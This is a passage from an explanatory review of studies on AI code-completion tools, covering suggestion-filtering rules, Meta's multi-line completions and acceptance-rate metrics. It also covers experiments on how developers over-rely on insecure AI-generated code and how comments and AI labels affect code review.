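A suggestion takes up the programmer's time even if they reject it. Mozannar and colleagues turned this into a rule for when to display a suggestion. Let *W* be the time the programmer would need to write the code alone, *V* the time to check the suggestion, *E* the time to edit it after accepting, *L* the time spent waiting for it, and *p* the probability that the programmer accepts. These are all expected values, because nobody knows them exactly beforehand.

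Without the suggestion, the code takes *W*. With it, the programmer waits and checks in any case, then edits if they accept and writes the code themselves if they don't. The expected total is

*L* + *V* + *pE* + (1 − *p*)*W*.

Subtracting this from *W* gives the time saved, *p*(*W* − *E*) − *V* − *L*. This is positive only when

*p* > (*V* + *L*) / (*W* − *E*).

If checking a suggestion takes 5 seconds, accepting it saves 20 seconds of writing, and it appears at once, then *p* must exceed 5/20, or 25%, for the programmer to save time on average. At a 40% chance of acceptance they gain an average of 3 seconds, and at 10% they lose 3. If they also wait one second for the suggestion, the threshold rises to 30%. Waiting counts only if the programmer notices it, so someone who keeps typing while the model works loses no time.

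The rule assumes that editing accepted code takes less time than writing it would, and that a rejected suggestion is worthless. The second assumption is often false, because a programmer may reject a function and still learn from it which library to use. The rule also doesn't count undetected errors. If someone accepts the month-first `parseDate` and fixes it, the time spent on the fix counts as editing time, but if they never notice the mistake, the rule counts 20 seconds saved.

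Mozannar and colleagues couldn't apply the full rule because they couldn't predict the times accurately. Their best prediction of how long a programmer would spend checking a suggestion explained only 13% of the variation, so they predicted only *p* and hid suggestions for which it was low.

Their filter works in two stages. When the programmer pauses, the first stage uses only the existing code and the session so far to predict whether the programmer would accept a suggestion. For instance, someone who has rejected the last 30 suggestions will probably reject the next. If the prediction has high confidence, the filter decides without calling the language model, which saves computing and waiting time. Otherwise, the tool generates a suggestion, and the second stage uses its content to decide whether to display it. The researchers recommend a keyboard shortcut for bringing up hidden suggestions.

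The researchers tested the filter on two weeks of Copilot logs from 535 Python programmers at Microsoft. The logs covered nearly 1,675 hours of ordinary work and 168,807 displayed suggestions, of which the programmers accepted about a fifth. Since the programmers had already accepted or rejected every suggestion, the researchers could work out what the filter would have hidden. The table shows the results for two of the filter's settings, scaled to 1,000 suggestions.

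| | No filter | Cautious filter | Strong filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Displayed | 1,000 | 747 | 471 |
| Hidden | 0 | 253 | 529 |
| Hidden although the programmer would have accepted | 0 | 13 | 46 |
| Accepted | 225 | 212 | 179 |
| Acceptance rate | 22.5% | 28% | 38% |

With the cautious filter, the model would also have generated about 129 fewer of the 1,000 suggestions. For the strong filter, the paper reports an acceptance rate of 45.6%, which the researchers expect is too high. One reason is that the formula wrongly subtracts 4.6% of the accepted suggestions. The filter actually hides suggestions developers would have accepted that make up 4.6% of all suggestions, or about a fifth of the accepted ones. Correcting this error gives a rate of 38%.

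Whether losing that fifth is worthwhile depends on how long checking takes. With the invented figures from above, 5 seconds to check a suggestion and 20 seconds saved by each accepted one, programmers would lose 500 seconds overall on the 1,000 unfiltered suggestions but save about 1,225 with the strong filter. If checking took only one second, they would save 3,500 seconds with no filter and only about 3,110 with the strong one. A filter therefore helps most where suggestions take longer to check. A company can't tell from the acceptance rate which case it is in, because the strong filter has the highest rate in both.

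The test was retrospective, and programmers might behave differently if the tool interrupted them less. GitHub built a minimal version of the filter into Copilot in early 2023 and found that such filters raise the acceptance rate. Mozannar and colleagues say that only a study with programmers could show whether the filters also help them get more done.

Sun, Du and colleagues (2022), in *Don't Complete It!*, studied how the code a programmer has already written affects suggestions. They cut 383 pieces of Java code at random points, asked Copilot to continue, and judged 200 of the continuations unhelpful. In most of these cases, the existing code gave too little information. It depended on knowledge of the particular project in 180 cases and left the intention vague in 155. In 94, it used meaningless names such as `ss` or `abc`, and even a better model can't guess what such variables are supposed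 to contain. Many cases had more than one of these faults. A fourth pattern, which the researchers call "unopen context", occurred only four times.

Sun and colleagues then trained small predictors to block such requests before they reached the language model. The best one blocked 20% of requests, and 97.4% of those would have led to an unhelpful completion. The average acceptance rate for the models CodeGen2 and StarCoder rose from 27.4% to 33.0%. A prediction took about 0.005 seconds, compared with 1.7 to 3.9 seconds for a completion of ten tokens (word fragments). However, the researchers had people label which completions a programmer would accept, rather than observing programmers using the tool.

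A simpler way to reduce unwanted suggestions is to show them only on request. Mozannar and colleagues argue against relying on this, because programmers would have to know when the tool is likely to help, and asking interrupts their work too. In *The RealHumanEval* (Mozannar, Chen and colleagues, 2024), people were three to ten times more likely to accept a suggestion they had requested than one that appeared by itself. People ask when they want help, so this doesn't mean the requested code was better.

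### Meta's move from single lines to whole blocks

Until 2023, CodeCompose offered Meta's engineers only the rest of the current line. Extending it to several lines created a layout problem, because a long suggestion in grey text pushes the programmer's own code down the screen. Dunay and colleagues call this a "jarring" effect. In their example, the cursor is between the first line of a sorting function and an existing line, `test1 = 1`. When the body of the function appears in grey, the existing line jumps down, and the programmer has to find it again as well as read the suggestion. One engineer complained of having to look away from the line they were writing to see what had happened.

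Meta's remedy depends on the scope, which is the block of code containing the cursor, such as the body of a function or `if` statement. CodeCompose analyses the file and offers several lines only if the cursor is at the end of the innermost block. It then cuts off anything the model wrote beyond that block. After `function parseDate(text) {`, for example, the tool may suggest the whole body but not a second function that the model wrote after it. Code further down still moves, but it belongs to an outer block that the programmer probably isn't thinking about. In the middle of an existing function, the tool offers at most one line. If there is code to the right of the cursor, other than closing brackets, it offers nothing. A programmer can also press a key to request a longer suggestion.

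Longer suggestions also took longer to generate. The tool discards a suggestion as soon as the programmer types another character, so many never appeared. When Meta introduced the longer suggestions in mid-June, the number of suggestions displayed per person dropped sharply. The engineers added a small spinning symbol at the cursor to show that a suggestion was on its way, and they sped up the tool in several steps. The median wait for a suggestion of several lines fell from 2 seconds to 0.75 seconds, and by the end of August the number of displayed suggestions had almost recovered.

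Multi-line suggestions then made up 16% of the suggestions engineers saw and 42% of the characters they accepted. Meta also measured keystrokes saved, defined as accepted characters divided by typed characters. This figure rose from 9% to 17%, and multi-line suggestions account for only part of the rise, although the abstract attributes all of it to them. The new display brought the figure to 13%, with multi-line suggestions contributing 5 points and single-line suggestions 8, down from 9. The rise from 13% to 17% came with a new model, CodeLlama-7B, which improved both kinds of suggestion.

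Engineers at Meta accepted 29% of both short and long suggestions. The tool displayed long suggestions only in the places that suited them best, so the equal rates don't show that engineers are indifferent to length. Meta counted a suggestion as displayed only if it stayed on the screen for more than 750 milliseconds. Excluding suggestions that disappeared sooner raises the acceptance rate, so the 29% can't be compared directly with the rates at other companies.

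Fewer than 0.1% of users switched off the longer suggestions, and most of the comments Dunay and colleagues quote are enthusiastic. One engineer, however, wrote that the first lines were often good but the suggestion then went on too long. Another rarely found the longer suggestions useful and had trouble after accepting them by accident. Meta counts a character as accepted even if the engineer deletes it a minute later, so its measures don't reflect either complaint.

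### Acceptance as a goal

A tool that chooses between suggestions by predicted acceptance tends to favour partial completions, because a longer suggestion is more likely to include something the programmer doesn't want. If each line of a four-line function independently has a 90% chance of being what the programmer wants, all four lines will be right only about 66% of the time, so the tool would offer just the first line.

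Mozannar and colleagues tested this on HumanEval, a set of 164 small Python problems. For each problem, they cut the correct solution off after every token, producing candidates that ranged from one token to the complete answer. All the candidates were correct, but the complete one was the most useful. They then used a predictor trained on the Copilot logs to select the candidate most likely to be accepted by programmers.

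When the predictor received only the problem description, it chose candidates of all lengths almost equally often. When it also received the first one to three lines of the solution, as it would during real work, it chose a candidate from the shortest fifth for more than 60 of the 164 problems, and a single token for at least 40. The predictor was trained only on suggestions that Copilot displayed in 2022, so if those were mostly short, some of the bias toward short suggestions may come from the data.

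*The RealHumanEval* compared how often people accepted suggestions with how much they got done. Mozannar, Chen and colleagues recruited 243 people, 80% of them computer science students, and gave them 35 minutes to solve as many short programming tasks as they could. A control group worked without AI. Three groups received inline completions from CodeLlama-7b, the larger CodeLlama-34b or GPT-3.5, and four groups chatted with one of these models or GPT-4o. The models are now old, but the comparison between the two measures is still informative.

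| Model | Inline completions accepted | Time per task compared with no AI |
|---|---|---|
| CodeLlama-7b | 9% | 10 seconds longer |
| CodeLlama-34b | 5% | 64 seconds shorter |
| GPT-3.5 | 15% | 78 seconds shorter |

People without AI averaged 400 seconds per task. The times in the table combine the inline and chat groups for each model. GPT-3.5 had the highest acceptance rate and the fastest times, but of the two CodeLlama models, the one with the higher acceptance rate was slower and saved no time compared with working without AI.

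The evidence for the reversal is only suggestive. The difference between 5% and 9% could be due to chance, and so could the time saved with CodeLlama-34b compared with the control group. Within the chat groups alone, people with CodeLlama-34b were 22.8% faster than those with CodeLlama-7b. That difference is probably real, though the margin of error runs from about 3% to 39%. No model significantly increased the number of tasks people completed.

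The participants' comments suggest why they accepted so little from CodeLlama-34b. Over half said its completions lacked context, and some completions were in the wrong programming language. Such suggestions are easy to dismiss, so they may annoy people without wasting much of their time.

The researchers also checked whether accepted completions were still in the code, unchanged, after 15, 30 and 60 seconds. Those from GPT-3.5 and CodeLlama-34b lasted more often than those from CodeLlama-7b, which is consistent with the task times. Persistence matched the task times better than acceptance did, although it covers only accepted suggestions.

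### The case for counting acceptances

In this experiment, the three models ranked in the same order by acceptance rate as by how helpful people found them, with GPT-3.5 highest and CodeLlama-34b lowest.

The best-known argument for using acceptance rate as a measure comes from *Productivity Assessment of Neural Code Completion* (Ziegler, Kalliamvakou and colleagues, 2022). The researchers emailed a survey to 17,420 people who were using the free preview of Copilot for their everyday work. Respondents rated their agreement with 12 statements about their experience, including that Copilot made them more productive. The researchers compared the answers with the respondents' usage data, including how often Copilot showed a suggestion, how many suggestions people accepted per hour, and how many accepted suggestions were still unchanged after periods from 30 seconds to 10 minutes. *Developers'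 Experience with Generative AI Beyond Productivity Assessment* reports that, of all the usage measures in the study, acceptance rate had the strongest correlation with perceived productivity.

Acceptance did better than persistence, perhaps because people value a suggestion that gives them a starting point, even if they rewrite most of it. Persistence counts such a suggestion as a failure. How people feel about a tool matters to a company in its own right, since it affects whether they keep using it.

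However, developers can misjudge how productive they are. *Developers' Experience with Generative AI Beyond Productivity Assessment* also describes a controlled experiment in which people underestimated how much Copilot had sped them up, while the students in *Expectation vs. Experience* preferred Copilot without any measurable gain. The survey also can't establish causation, because people who already like a tool may accept more of its suggestions.

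The acceptance rate is more useful when a company compares two versions of the same tool in a randomised trial and also looks at other measures. Dunay and colleagues tracked waiting times, the number of suggestions displayed, the acceptance rate and the amount of accepted code, so they could recognise their second speed-up as an improvement even though the acceptance rate fell.

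## How often do wrong suggestions get through?

Usage logs can't show how often wrong suggestions get through, so the evidence on over-reliance comes mainly from small studies in which researchers watched people work or inspected their finished code. Many of these studies are about security. A programmer who checks only whether the program works can easily miss a security flaw, as with the mistake in `parseDate`, because the program still runs and may give the expected answer on ordinary input.

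### Less secure code and more confidence in it

Perry, Srivastava and colleagues (2022), in *Do Users Write More Insecure Code with AI Assistants?*, gave 47 people a series of programming tasks, each with a well-known security trap. Two-thirds were undergraduates, 19% graduate students and 15% professionals. The researchers randomly assigned 33 of them to use an assistant that ran on OpenAI's codex-davinci-002, while the other 14 worked without AI. Participants with the assistant typed requests in a separate window and copied what they wanted into their code. Both groups could search the web and had up to two hours.

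The table shows the share of participants whose answer contained no security mistake. The researchers dropped a sixth task because its wording was too vague.

| Task | With the assistant | Without |
|---|---|---|
| Encrypt and decrypt text (Python) | 21% | 43% |
| Sign a message (Python) | 3% | 21% |
| Open files from one permitted folder only (Python) | 12% | 29% |
| Add an entry to a database (JavaScript) | 36% | 50% |
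| Write a number with commas (C) | 21% | 14% |

In the folder task, one participant asked the assistant for a function that opens a file, then asked it to refuse files outside `/safedir`. The assistant proposed checking that the file's path starts with `/safedir`, and the participant accepted. But this check also allows `/safedir/../secret`, where the two dots lead back out of the folder. A quick test with one file inside the folder and one outside would not reveal the problem. People who solved the task securely tended to know about it already or found out about it while searching the web. Perry and colleagues suspect that people with the assistant searched less.

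Another participant wrote tests for the assistant's message-signing code and submitted the code when it passed them. The code signed messages correctly but not securely, and the tests checked only whether the signatures were correct.

On every task, people with the assistant rated their answers as more secure, on average, than people without it did. People who trusted the assistant more tended to do worse. In the folder task, those with insecure answers rated their trust in it at 4.0 on average, compared with 1.5 for the four people with secure answers. This doesn't show that trust caused the mistakes, because participants gave the ratings after the tasks, and anyone who had caught the assistant making an error would probably have rated it lower. Secure answers also tended to differ more from the assistant's code, and 87% of them required significant edits to it.

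The evidence is weaker than the abstract's claim that people with the assistant wrote "significantly less secure code". The 3% and 21% for signing a message represent one person and three people. In the database task, the main risk was SQL injection, in which an attacker types a database command into an ordinary field such as a name. According to the paper's text, 36% of people with the assistant wrote code vulnerable to this attack, compared with 7% of the others. The paper's results table gives 21% for the others, and with that figure the difference could easily be due to chance. When the researchers combined the five tasks and allowed for differences in experience, using the assistant was still associated with less secure code, but the result narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance (p = 0.056).

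### A much smaller effect in C

In *Lost at C*, Sandoval, Pearce and colleagues (2022) analysed the work of 58 people, nearly all students, who had two weeks to write 11 functions for a shopping-list program in C. Half, chosen at random, received inline completions from code-cushman-001, a less powerful Codex model, in an editor built to work like Copilot. Everyone could search the web and run the basic tests that came with the assignment.

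Three researchers then read the code together, without knowing who had written it, and marked the security bugs. Both groups averaged about two severe bugs per function in C, where programmers have to manage memory themselves.

Sandoval and colleagues tested whether assistance raised the number of severe bugs per line by more than 10%. This kind of test comes from medicine, where a new treatment may be acceptable if its side effects are at most slightly worse than those of the alternative. For functions that compiled (could be translated into a runnable program), they ruled out an increase that large (p = 0.04). For functions that also passed the basic tests, the result fell just short of the usual threshold for ruling this out (p = 0.06).

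The 10% is a limit that the researchers chose in advance. *Using AI Assistants in Software Development* (2024) instead reports it as a finding that assistance caused 10% more security bugs. In fact, people with assistance had fewer severe bugs per line on average. A count per line falls when code gets longer, however, even if the number of mistakes stays the same. Other ways of counting are less favourable to the tool:

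| | With completions | Without |
|---|---|---|
| Functions that compiled | 204 | 139 |
| Severe bugs in those functions | 451 | 290 |
| Severe bugs per function | 2.21 | 2.09 |

People with completions wrote slightly more bugs per function. Their total was 56% higher, mostly because they finished more functions. A team that uses the time it saves to release more code may therefore release more bugs, even if each function is as safe as before.

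The researchers also traced where the bugs in the assisted group's code came from. Participants had written 63% of the bugs themselves, and 36% came from suggestions they had accepted and sometimes modified. They had also written about 60% of the lines, so suggested code was about as likely to contain a bug as code they wrote themselves.

*Lost at C* gives enough detail to calculate how often people accepted suggestions containing one particular bug. The shopping list program should copy each item's name, but code with this bug stores only the name's location in memory, which may later hold something else. Sandoval and colleagues list 24 people in the assisted group whose finished program contained the bug. These people saw it in 230 suggestions and accepted 53 of them, or 23%. Excluding one person who saw it 69 times and accepted it five times, the rate is 30%. The list leaves out people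 whose finished programs didn't have the bug, so the rate for the whole assisted group was probably lower.

A low rate per suggestion gives little protection if the tool keeps repeating the mistake. A programmer who has a 23% chance of accepting the bug each time and sees it five times has about a 73% chance of accepting it at least once. In the experiment, 20 of the 24 people accepted it at least once. One of the other four rejected the only suggestion that contained the bug, then wrote the same bug twice. The suggestion may have anchored this person, who might also have made the mistake anyway.

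Sandoval and colleagues also had the same model write ten whole programs by itself, keeping any function that compiled, and checked five of the programs for security bugs. The functions in those five that passed the basic tests contained an average of 2.39 severe bugs, compared with 2.24 for students with completions. The comparison is rough because it includes only 18 of the model's functions, but it provides no evidence that the students' judgement filtered out many security bugs.

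### Why the two experiments differ

The most plausible explanation is that people without AI had different chances of getting the task right in the two studies. Most of Perry and colleagues' tasks have a safe solution that a programmer can look up, such as a suitable encryption library or the standard way to pass a name to a database. Someone who accepts the assistant's code may never come across that solution. In the shopping list task, safety depends more on handling memory carefully in every function, and students without AI made about as many mistakes as those with it. Perry and colleagues' C task fits this explanation. Few people in either group solved it securely, and there was no large difference between the groups overall, although people with the assistant more often wrote code that fails on very large numbers.

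The form of the suggestions may also matter. Perry and colleagues' participants could copy a complete solution from a separate window, whereas the completions in *Lost at C* were limited to 64 tokens. A short completion leaves more decisions to the programmer. Participants in *Lost at C* also had two weeks, while Perry and colleagues' participants had two hours.

Model quality probably doesn't explain the difference, because the less secure code came from the experiment with the stronger model. But neither experiment varied these conditions one at a time, and both were small enough that the true effects could be closer together than the results suggest.

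Both models are now obsolete. *Using AI Assistants in Software Development* cites a 2023 replication in which the share of insecure suggestions fell from 36.54% to 27.25%. These figures don't measure how many suggestions people accept. Suppose 30 of 100 suggestions are wrong and a programmer accepts half of the wrong ones, so 15 get through. If a better model makes only 10 mistakes and the programmer, now used to good code, accepts nine of them, fewer errors get through even though their over-reliance has risen from 50% to 90%.

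### Attention to security with a newer model

In *From Preventive to Reactive*, Bappy, Hossain and colleagues (2026) interviewed 15 professional developers about security and AI. All had one to five years of experience. Right after the interview, 14 of them did a coding task with Gemini 2.5 Pro, a much more capable model than those in the earlier experiments. They could choose to add a feature that lets users update their profile, set up a new project, or fix a fault that mixed up different users' uploaded files. The instructions didn't mention security.

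Only two of the 14 developers caught a security problem that the instructions hadn't pointed out. One saw that the generated code for updating a profile took the user's identity from the incoming request instead of from the login, so anyone could change anyone else's profile. After an initial fix, the other asked the AI whether any security concerns remained. The AI pointed out the risk of an attack that overloads the service, which the developer said they hadn't thought of.

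The other 12 either didn't review the code for security or were satisfied with code that still had vulnerabilities. The paper doesn't report how many wrong suggestions each person saw or accepted, so 12 in 14 isn't an over-reliance rate. Most participants also left security out of their first prompt, though the paper gives the number as 14 in one place and 12 in another.

The participants had just spent part of an hour talking about security, which should have made them more alert than usual. But nothing depended on the result. One developer was satisfied with the code but said he wouldn't have been satisfied with it at work.

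Bappy and colleagues conclude that AI assistants lead developers to think about security when reviewing code instead of when writing it. Developers described this shift in interviews, and one said he had become lazy and no longer read code line by line. The coding sessions can't show that AI caused developers to overlook security, because nobody did the tasks without it. Developers also overlooked security before these tools existed, and in Perry and colleagues' experiment, on four of the five tasks, most people without AI failed to write secure code.

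The researchers also report that experience with AI didn't predict who would catch a problem, but with only two successes, the study could hardly have detected such a pattern.

### Counting biased decisions

Another approach is to study how people decide instead of what errors they leave behind. For *Cognitive Biases in LLM-Assisted Software Development* (Zhou, Saghi and colleagues, 2026), researchers watched seven students and seven professionals each work on their own projects for an hour while thinking aloud. Participants chose their AI tools, most often ChatGPT. The researchers divided the sessions into 2,013 actions, such as reading code, running it, writing a prompt or adopting a suggestion. A large language model was involved in 808 of them.

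To decide what counted as bias, the team collected 239 named biases from a review of software research and from Wikipedia. They kept 90 that could affect work with a language model and grouped them into 15 categories with a psychologist's help. Two researchers then reviewed each participant's actions and comments and discussed which categories applied until they agreed.

The category "Suggester Preference", which includes automation bias, covers cases in which a developer prefers an automated proposal without evidence that it is better. For example, a participant who wanted a dashboard copied ChatGPT's code without reviewing it. When the code failed, he copied code from another tool, again without reviewing it, until he had a version that ran without errors after seven minutes. The researchers applied this category to 102 of the 808 actions. The most common category, with 156 actions, was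 "Instant Gratification", which means choosing a quick result despite later drawbacks.

The researchers linked 456 of the 808 actions involving a language model (56.4%) to at least one bias, compared with 527 of the 1,205 other actions (43.7%). The paper's abstract misreports the 56.4% as the share of biased actions that involved a language model. That share is 46.4% (456 of 983).

The gap of nearly 13 percentage points doesn't show that the tools caused the bias. Developers chose when to use a language model, and they may have done so when the work was hard, unfamiliar or rushed. People tend to take shortcuts then, with or without AI. The researchers also knew which actions involved a model when they labelled them, and this may have influenced their judgement. The statistical test treats the 2,013 actions as independent, although they come from only 14 people, each with their own habits.

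Zhou and colleagues also labelled the same actions using ten older categories of bias from an earlier study of developers working without language models. They linked 47.1% of actions to a bias, compared with 45.7% in the earlier study. The participants and projects were different, but the similar rates suggest that language models don't cause a large overall increase in bias. They may instead change which actions are biased.

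A biased decision can turn out well. As a rough measure of harm, Zhou and colleagues counted how often developers later undid, redid or discarded an action. They did so for 29.8% of the actions that the researchers had labelled as biased, about the same as the 29.5% for all actions involving a language model. The rate for Suggester Preference was only 21.5%, perhaps because many of the suggestions were right, or because the developers hadn't noticed the errors by the end of the hour.

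Fixation, which includes anchoring, had the highest rate among the common categories, at 43.4%. One participant copied ChatGPT's code for reading a file, got an error, and blamed the programming environment. She ran copies of the same code repeatedly before realising the file path was wrong.

### What developers say about checking

In a January 2026 survey by Sonar, 96% of developers said they didn't fully trust AI-generated code, but only 48% said they always checked it before committing it. Sonar sells code-checking tools, so it has a commercial interest in this gap. A developer may also distrust AI suggestions in general but not always check them, because they see no need to check a one-line completion that matches what they were about to type.

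The 48% figure for always checking could overstate or understate how much careful checking happens. People may describe their habits as better than they are, and "checking" can mean reading every line or only seeing that the program starts. The other 52% may leave one suggestion in a hundred unchecked, or most of them.

de Souza Santos, Santos and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring Dependence, Overreliance, and Addiction Related Behaviors*, surveyed 119 software professionals from 17 countries. Most said that they wouldn't be comfortable using AI-generated code in a live product without human review, and a smaller group would accept this only for less critical tasks. Yet about half said that they often or very often turned to a language model before documentation or colleagues. A clear majority also reported frequently relying on a model instead of engaging with coworkers or meetings.

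The researchers treat these habits as signs of over-reliance, which is a broader use of the term, since a person can ask an AI tool first and still reject its wrong answers. The habits may still let more errors through. In Perry and colleagues' folder task, some people learned the safe method from the web, and a colleague might have known it too. Senior professionals were less likely than others to say they consult a language model before documentation or colleagues. The researchers recruited participants mainly through a paid online platform and say the survey can't show how common these habits are among software engineers.

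Observing developers gives more reason to doubt what they say. Several of Bappy and colleagues' participants described the AI as a junior colleague whose work they had to review, and these participants were more likely to describe careful review habits. But they didn't consistently ask for secure code in the coding task. Their trust ratings were mostly between 4 and 7 out of 10, which also suggests caution, but only two people caught a problem that hadn't been mentioned.

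Developers whose behaviour doesn't match what they say can still sincerely believe that AI-generated code needs checking. They may read the code, run it, and consider it checked. In Perry and colleagues' experiment, the participant who tested the message-signing code had done more checking than many people do, but didn't know what else to look for. Asking developers whether they check can't reveal this lack of knowledge, and reminding them to check may not help if they repeat the same test.

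### Right suggestions that people reject

Under-reliance receives much less attention, partly because a rejected suggestion leaves little evidence. Zhou and colleagues saw one developer ask ChatGPT for help with a fault and receive a wrong answer. That mistake made him stop evaluating its answers, and when ChatGPT later gave the correct one, he dismissed it because he thought it was repeating itself.

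The researchers linked 31 of the 808 actions involving a language model to "Self-preference", in which people put too much weight on their own judgement or code. That is less than a third of the number linked to "Suggester Preference". But these categories describe reasons for a decision, and the study didn't count how many correct suggestions participants rejected.

Some developers avoid asking AI for suggestions. One of Bappy and colleagues' participants said he didn't trust AI to debug code and wouldn't use it for that. A developer who doesn't ask may lose as much useful help as one who rejects good suggestions, although this isn't strictly under-reliance because there is no suggestion to reject.

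Under-reliance usually just wastes time. Rejecting a correct `parseDate` and writing an equally good one takes a few minutes, while accepting the month-first version may leave the shop recording wrong dates for months. So it makes sense to tolerate some under-reliance where mistakes do serious harm. But rejecting a correct suggestion can also introduce an error, because the programmer may replace it with something worse. The students in *Lost at C* put bugs into their own code about as often as they accepted them from the tool.

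None of these studies measures over-reliance or under-reliance in daily work. The 23% for one bug in *Lost at C* comes from students who used a 2022 model, and the security tasks were chosen because they are easy to get wrong. To measure the rates at a company, researchers would have to sample suggestions from its logs, including rejected ones, and have people who know the projects judge whether each was right for its purpose. They would also need to know whether programmers had looked at each rejected suggestion.

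Even those two rates would not measure what happens after a programmer accepts a wrong suggestion. Programmers catch some of these mistakes when they run the code and others when automated tests fail. Colleagues catch more if they review the change, and the rest reach the software's users. To measure how many are caught at each stage, researchers would have to follow the same suggestions for months, because a mistake like the one in `parseDate` may go unnoticed until a customer asks why an order from 3 April is dated 4 March.

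## Do comments, explanations and AI labels change the verdict?

A suggestion may come with a comment (a note in the code that the computer ignores), an explanation in a chat, or a label identifying it as AI-written. These may affect what a programmer thinks of the suggestion, even though they don't change what `parseDate` does with 03/04/2026.

### Comments and how much code people adopt

Li, Treude and Turel (2025), in *Do Comments and Expertise Still Matter?*, tested the effect of code comments in a study of 173 programmers recruited through Prolific, a paid research platform. Nearly half worked in IT, and about 30% were students in related fields. Each participant first had up to ten minutes to solve a short JavaScript exercise alone, such as removing duplicates from a sorted list. They then saw a solution by GPT-4, with comments for one group and without for the other, and could revise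 their own code using all, some or none of it. Everyone knew that an AI had written the solution.

Li and colleagues compared each participant's final code with GPT-4's solution, using four measures of similarity, whereas earlier researchers had mostly asked people whether they intended to use AI-generated code. Two of the measures count identical lines, ignoring spaces and comments. If 8 lines match between GPT-4's 10-line solution and a participant's 20-line program, the participant has used 80% of the AI's lines, and these make up 40% of their program. The other two measures make the same comparison with JPlag, a plagiarism detector for programming assignments, which recognises copied structure even if someone has changed the names in the code. The researchers combined all four measures into one score.

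Participants who received comments scored higher by about a third of a standard deviation (p = 0.027). If the scores follow a bell curve, a random person from the group with comments would have adopted more than a random person from the other group about 59% of the time, compared with 50% if comments had no effect. The margin of error runs from almost no effect to nearly twice this size. Judging by the reported statistics, comments and expertise together explain less than 5% of the variation in the scores. (The paper prints the p-value for this overall model as 0.46, but the other figures imply 0.046.)

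The experiment may not have isolated the effect of comments. GPT-4 wrote the two versions of each solution in response to separate requests, one for code with "meaningful comments" and one for code without comments. Li and colleagues don't report whether the code was otherwise identical. If the commented versions also had simpler code, that could have contributed to the result.

The researchers expected comments to matter less to experts, who can understand code without them. They measured expertise by asking about programming experience, JavaScript skill and familiarity with the topic of the exercise, and found no sign of such a difference. They conclude that comments increase adoption regardless of expertise, but the data do not establish this. The estimate is so uncertain that, for people with well above average expertise, comments might have no effect or twice the average effect. The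 sample also included few experienced programmers, with only a quarter having programmed for more than five years.

### Understanding or persuasion?

Comments may increase adoption because they help people understand the code, or because they make it look professional. These explanations lead to different predictions when the code is wrong:

| | Right suggestion | Wrong suggestion |
|---|---|---|
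| Comments help people understand the code | Accepted more often | Accepted less often |
| Comments make the code more persuasive | Accepted more often | Accepted more often |

The experiment used only correct solutions, so it covers only the first column, where the predictions are the same. Testing which predictions are right would also require incorrect solutions, with and without comments.

Earlier research on how people read code supports both explanations. Li and colleagues cite one study in which people understood commented code faster and answered more questions about it correctly. In another, even poor comments made people rate the code as easier to understand.

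For the date function, whether a comment changes the verdict depends on its content. The comment `// US format: month/day/year` would expose the mistake to anyone who knows that the shop writes the day first. The comment `// Convert the customer's date to a Date object` describes what the programmer wants and gives no hint that the function fails to do it. A model that wrongly treats the dates as American could generate either comment.

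Li and colleagues advise companies to include comments in generated code to encourage adoption. That is good advice when the code is right, but adopting more wrong code means more over-reliance, and their experiment can't show how often that would happen.

### Labels that say an AI wrote the code

Developers know when they've requested an AI suggestion, but they may not know that a colleague's pull request contains AI-written code, and its style doesn't necessarily reveal it. In *A Study on Developer Behaviors for Validating and Repairing LLM-Generated Code* (Tang, Chen and colleagues, 2024), 11 of the 14 participants who hadn't been told that Copilot wrote the code didn't realise it. In interviews, many participants praised the code's style, and several said it had more detailed comments than code written by people. Yet every piece of code they worked on contained at least one mistake, such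 as Copilot giving lions feathers in a zoo management program.

Tang and colleagues asked 28 people, mostly students, to find and fix the mistakes in three Java programs, giving them 20 minutes per program. Half of them, chosen at random, knew from the start that Copilot had written the code. Everyone could use Copilot for the repairs, and an eye tracker recorded where they looked.

| | Told that Copilot wrote the code | Not told |
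|---|---|---|
| Mistakes fixed | 57.7% | 44.6% |
| Time with eyes resting on one spot, per task | 254 seconds | 207 seconds |
| Time reading the task description | 49 seconds | 67 seconds |
| Self-rated effort | 6.4 | 5.6 |

People who knew the code came from Copilot fixed more mistakes and reported more effort. The difference in mistakes fixed was barely statistically significant (p = 0.042), with only 14 people in each group. The informed group also used Copilot nearly twice as often during repairs. That difference could be due to chance, but if it is real, some of their success may have come from Copilot rather than closer attention.

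Because every piece of code contained a mistake, the experiment can't show whether participants judged the code better or were just more suspicious of it. Someone who distrusted all AI-generated code would have done well, but in ordinary work might reject or rewrite correct code, which is under-reliance. Tang and colleagues cite some evidence of such suspicion from an earlier code review study, in which participants were less likely to accept pull requests they believed came from machines.

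Khojah, Gomes de Oliveira Neto and colleagues (2026), in *Same Scrutiny, More Time*, separated the effect of the label from the quality of the code. They took Python code from two open-source projects, using versions released before October 2021 to be confident that people had written it. They shortened the code to four files of about 77 lines each and planted faults in each file. Thirty-two software practitioners from 20 organisations, averaging seven years in the industry, reviewed the files as pull requests.

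Each participant saw four files. Two of them each had one or two passages labeled as generated by "CodeForgeAI", an invented tool, and the other two had no labels. The researchers varied which files had labels, so different people reviewed the same passage with and without one. Any difference in how they looked at it came from the label.

Reviewers spent longer on labelled code, and the difference grew with the passage's complexity. They spent about 5 seconds more on a six-line passage that otherwise took 15 seconds, and about 15 seconds (60%) more on a 25-line passage. There was hardly any difference for very short or simple passages. One reviewer said they would assume a person had a reason for writing strangely complex code, but would immediately find the same complexity odd in an AI-written function.

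The researchers also measured saccades, the quick jumps the eyes make between resting points. Short jumps suggest detailed reading and long ones suggest skimming. The label made no clear difference to how long the jumps were. Khojah and colleagues conclude that reviewers spent more time on labelled code without reviewing it more thoroughly, even though several said they had been more careful.

"Thorough" has a narrow meaning here, because a reviewer who reads a passage twice at the same pace makes eye jumps of the same length but may notice something the second time. Khojah and colleagues cite a study in which longer gazes at faulty code were associated with finding more bugs. They chose not to assess whether reviewers found the planted faults, and they don't compare how often reviewers approved the code or requested changes. The study therefore shows that a label attracts attention, but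 not whether it affects the verdict.

The label also included the prompt that had supposedly produced the code. Fourteen of the 32 reviewers said they used the prompt, some to understand the code and others to check that it matched the request. Some of the extra time may therefore have gone into comparing the code with the prompt, and a label without a prompt might have a smaller effect. The prompt could be more useful than the words "AI-generated" because it can show what the tool wasn't told. For example, a reviewer who sees "write a function that parses dates" above `parseDate` learns that the request didn't specify which date order the shop uses.

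Reviewers also disagreed about what to look for in code labeled as AI-generated. Those who trusted AI more expected working code with poor style, so they focused on readability and consistency. Those who trusted it less looked for errors in logic. Many worked for companies that ask employees to be especially careful with AI-generated code but don't explain what that involves. Khojah and colleagues recommend that companies define the checks they expect.

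### The features developers prefer

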